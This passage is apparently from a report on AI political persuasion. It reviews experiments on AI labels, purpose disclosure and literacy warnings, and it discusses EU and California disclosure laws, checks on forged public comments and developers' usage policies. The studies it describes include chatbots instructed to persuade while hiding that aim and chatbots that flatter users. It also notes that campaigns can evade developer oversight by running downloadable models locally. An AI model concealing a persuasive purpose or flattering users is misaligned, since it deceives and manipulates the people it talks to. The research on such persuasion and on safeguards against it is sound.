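Labeling a message as AI-written may damage the sender's reputation even if the message remains just as persuasive. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign used a person or a chatbot and whether it aimed to inform people or change their minds.

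The table shows how much each feature changed people's judgements on seven-point scales.

| Judgement | Chatbot instead of person: US / UK | Persuading instead of informing: US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Threat to own freedom of opinion | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |
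| Willingness to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |

People objected to the chatbot mainly as an improper way to campaign, while an open attempt to persuade felt more like pressure. Using a chatbot did not detectably change their willingness to take part. The two objections did not reinforce each other, although the researchers had expected people to react especially badly to a chatbot used openly to persuade them. In Britain, some of the negative reactions to using AI were weaker when the campaign was openly persuasive.

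Participants in the experiment reacted to a description of a campaign, and none of them talked to a chatbot or read an AI-written advertisement. People may care less about whether AI drafted a fifty-word message than about whether they will be talking to a machine. Still, a penalty of half a point on a seven-point scale gives campaigns a reason to keep quiet about using AI, which makes voluntary disclosure an unreliable safeguard.

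### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Telling people the purpose of a conversation reduces its effect much more than telling them they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on a GPT-5.6 model. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to conceal that aim. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label in the European Union's official design, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue for.

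| Disclosure | Average change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive instructions | 6.3 |

Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, including 98–99% of the group with no label, so people learned almost nothing new from the label. People who saw the instructions did learn something new, and they argued back more, thought the conversation more manipulative, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

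This is among the strongest results for any safeguard, but it has two weaknesses. An earlier experiment had found large effects on the same issues, so a disclosure may remove fewer points on other issues. Some of the drop may also be due to embarrassment, because people who have just read that a chatbot was instructed to persuade them may not want to admit that it succeeded. Politeness usually has the opposite effect and inflates persuasion results.

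The finding may not apply to ordinary advertisements. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when the persuasive intent was already obvious. GPT-4o's fifty-word message to men in the Southwest is obviously meant to persuade, since it ends by asking them to choose "pro-energy". Disclosure should matter more for a text that looks like neutral information or a letter from a neighbour.

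### Warnings before a conversation

A more general warning can be used even when nobody knows what a particular campaign told its chatbot to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested one in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked to a model that tried to change their views, which was GPT-4.1 on housing policy in the first experiment and Grok 4.5 on one of 15 political questions in the second.

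The warnings reduced persuasion by an estimated quarter to a half, depending on how the results are pooled. Orchinik and Rand's headline estimate is a 48% reduction (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Their other calculation, in points rather than percentages, gives a reduction of 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point shift without a warning. The results differ because the two methods give different weight to different topics.

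Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for. The reduction was 3.50 points, hardly different from the 3.23 points for the general warning alone. General trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could be due to chance. Embarrassment is less of a concern in the housing experiment because the outcome measure included choosing which charity should receive $100.

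Warnings do not always reduce AI's influence. In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people about slanted writing suggestions did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that, with chatbots that flatter their users, explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on whether people followed its advice. In both cases the AI appeared to be helping or agreeing with people, so they may have felt there was nothing to resist.

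### Do warnings weaken accurate messages?

Warning people that a chatbot is politically biased can make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued for the view that most academic economists hold, under instructions not to invent evidence or deceive. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party opposing their own. A stronger warning added the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

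| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Biased against your party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Biased against your party, with Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34.4% of those given no warning abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of those given the stronger warning. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, which is desirable when a chatbot is manipulative but not when its explanation is correct.

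A fourth group read only that AI systems may still have biases and that people should not treat them as the final word. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this mild caution. Orchinik and Rand's warning was as general as the mild caution, but it mentioned manipulation. Perhaps people resist a chatbot when they suspect a motive, but not when they are told only that it might be wrong.

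Opponents could easily use the same partisan warnings against a climate chatbot that corrects false claims about wind farms. Telling Republicans that the model leans left, whether or not it does, would probably make the correction less persuasive. The warnings worked on supporters of both parties, with no significant difference between them.

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on what people would otherwise have heard. Suppose that misleading and accurate messages are equally persuasive, that a share *q* of messages is misleading, and that a warning cuts the effect of misleading messages by a proportion *m* and of accurate ones by *a*. The warning helps on balance only if

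*q* × *m* > (1 − *q*) × *a*

If a safeguard weakens misleading and accurate messages equally, it is worthwhile only if more than half of all messages are misleading. If it halves the effect of misleading messages and reduces the effect of accurate ones by a quarter, more than a third must be misleading. Orchinik and Rand did not test accurate corrections, and DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test misleading arguments, so neither experiment can provide both *m*, the reduction for misleading messages, and *a*, the reduction for accurate ones.

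### An advertisement and a forged comment

Laws and company policies can require disclosure or forbid a use. The table shows how the main ones apply to two cases: a fifty-word energy advertisement written by a model, and an email sent to a regulator in the name of a resident who never agreed to it. The European rules apply only to messages in the EU, and the California rules only to messages in California.

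| Rule | Energy advertisement | Forged comment |
|---|---|---|
| EU political advertising regulation | Yes, if someone pays for it to influence a vote or a new rule | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act, disclosure of AI text | Only if nobody takes responsibility for reviewing it | No, if it is a private email |
| California's bot law | Only if a bot poses as human to win election votes or sales | No |
| California's SB 1159 | No | Only if officials can tell that AI submitted it |
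| Identity checks on comments | No | Yes, if they reach the resident |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Yes, if a campaign is behind it | Yes, as impersonation |

### European rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers political advertising, including paid messages designed to influence elections, laws or regulations. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label and show who paid for it. If the sponsor used personal data to target it, readers must also be told the main targeting criteria. An oil company's paid message against a proposed drilling ban would therefore need to name the company, whether a person or a model wrote it. A purely commercial advertisement for heating oil would not count as political.

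Naming the sponsor is closer to the disclosure that worked in the chatbot experiment than an AI label is, because the sponsor's name gives readers a clue to the motive. The regulation does not cover persuasive chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model for rules that would.

The AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. They require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and developers to add machine-readable marks to AI output. Organisations must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, this last duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must be substantive, according to Stephenson Harwood, another law firm. A campaign manager who carefully edits fifty words can meet that standard in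 a few minutes, so most professional advertisements could legally go without a label.

The duty probably would not apply to an emailed comment either. According to Greenberg Traurig's summary of the draft guidelines, the environment counts as a matter of public interest, but private messages do not count as published. A comment on a public website might count as published.

The rule for pictures is stricter and has no exemption for human review. Guidelines the European Commission (2026) issued in July treat a realistic AI image as a deep fake if viewers could take it for real, even if it shows a place that does not exist but could. In an EU campaign, the lifelike images of flooded cities from Bünzli and Eppler's experiments would probably need a visible label, while the schematic versions probably would not. Judging by the experiments' results, the label would do little to weaken the campaign.

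### California and checks on public comments

California's existing bot law forbids using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1159. These limits exclude comments on an air-quality rule. Laws elsewhere in the United States on AI in election advertising mostly cover faked pictures, audio and video, so they would rarely apply to a short text about gas or wind power.

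California's SB 1159, which the governor had signed by the end of September 2026, directly addresses public comments. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026), published while the bill was in the legislature, reported that it was meant to stop AI systems from counting as members of the public. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed regulations, planning and zoning among the decisions the bill could affect. California laws normally take effect the January after they are signed.

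It is hard to tell which comments to disregard, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) names verification at scale as the law's main practical challenge. A forged comment carries a real resident's name, and nothing in its wording proves who or what wrote it. In Southern California, the firm behind the emails denies having used AI. If so, a rule about AI would not apply to them. Takemura reports that clean-air advocates want investigators to determine whether anyone committed identity theft, which does not depend on whether AI wrote the emails.

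The South Coast air district is considering human verification for every comment, according to Planning Magazine. The check has to reach the named person through an address or phone number that the campaign's organiser did not supply. Proving that a human is at the keyboard would not be enough, because that human can type in somebody else's name.

Checking afterwards would also reject many genuine comments. Of the 172 people the district contacted, two confirmed that they had sent a comment. At that rate, accepting only confirmed comments would have left about 230 of the 20,000, however many were genuine. Asking people to confirm when they comment should lose far fewer genuine comments, but it would still deter some people, particularly those without reliable internet access or with reason to avoid giving a government agency their details.

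### What developers forbid

AI companies can also bar campaigns from using their models. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, ban political campaigning, lobbying and impersonation. A month earlier, Anthropic had replaced its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deception and on targeting voters. A fifty-word argument for gas heating could therefore break OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's.

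The rule is hard to enforce because a request for fifty words in favour of drilling looks much the same whether it comes from a lobbyist, a student or a researcher. GPT-4o wrote all 440 messages that Islam requested. A company has a better chance of noticing thousands of requests for letters in different residents' names, but a campaign can spread them over several accounts, or write a few templates and vary them with other software. Requiring models to be accurate would not help much either, because a campaign can use true statements to make a one-sided case against a carbon tax.

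Downloadable models weaken all of these controls. Llama-3.3, which wrote a third of the messages in Islam's audit, can run on a campaign's own computers, where its developer cannot see the prompts or cut off access.
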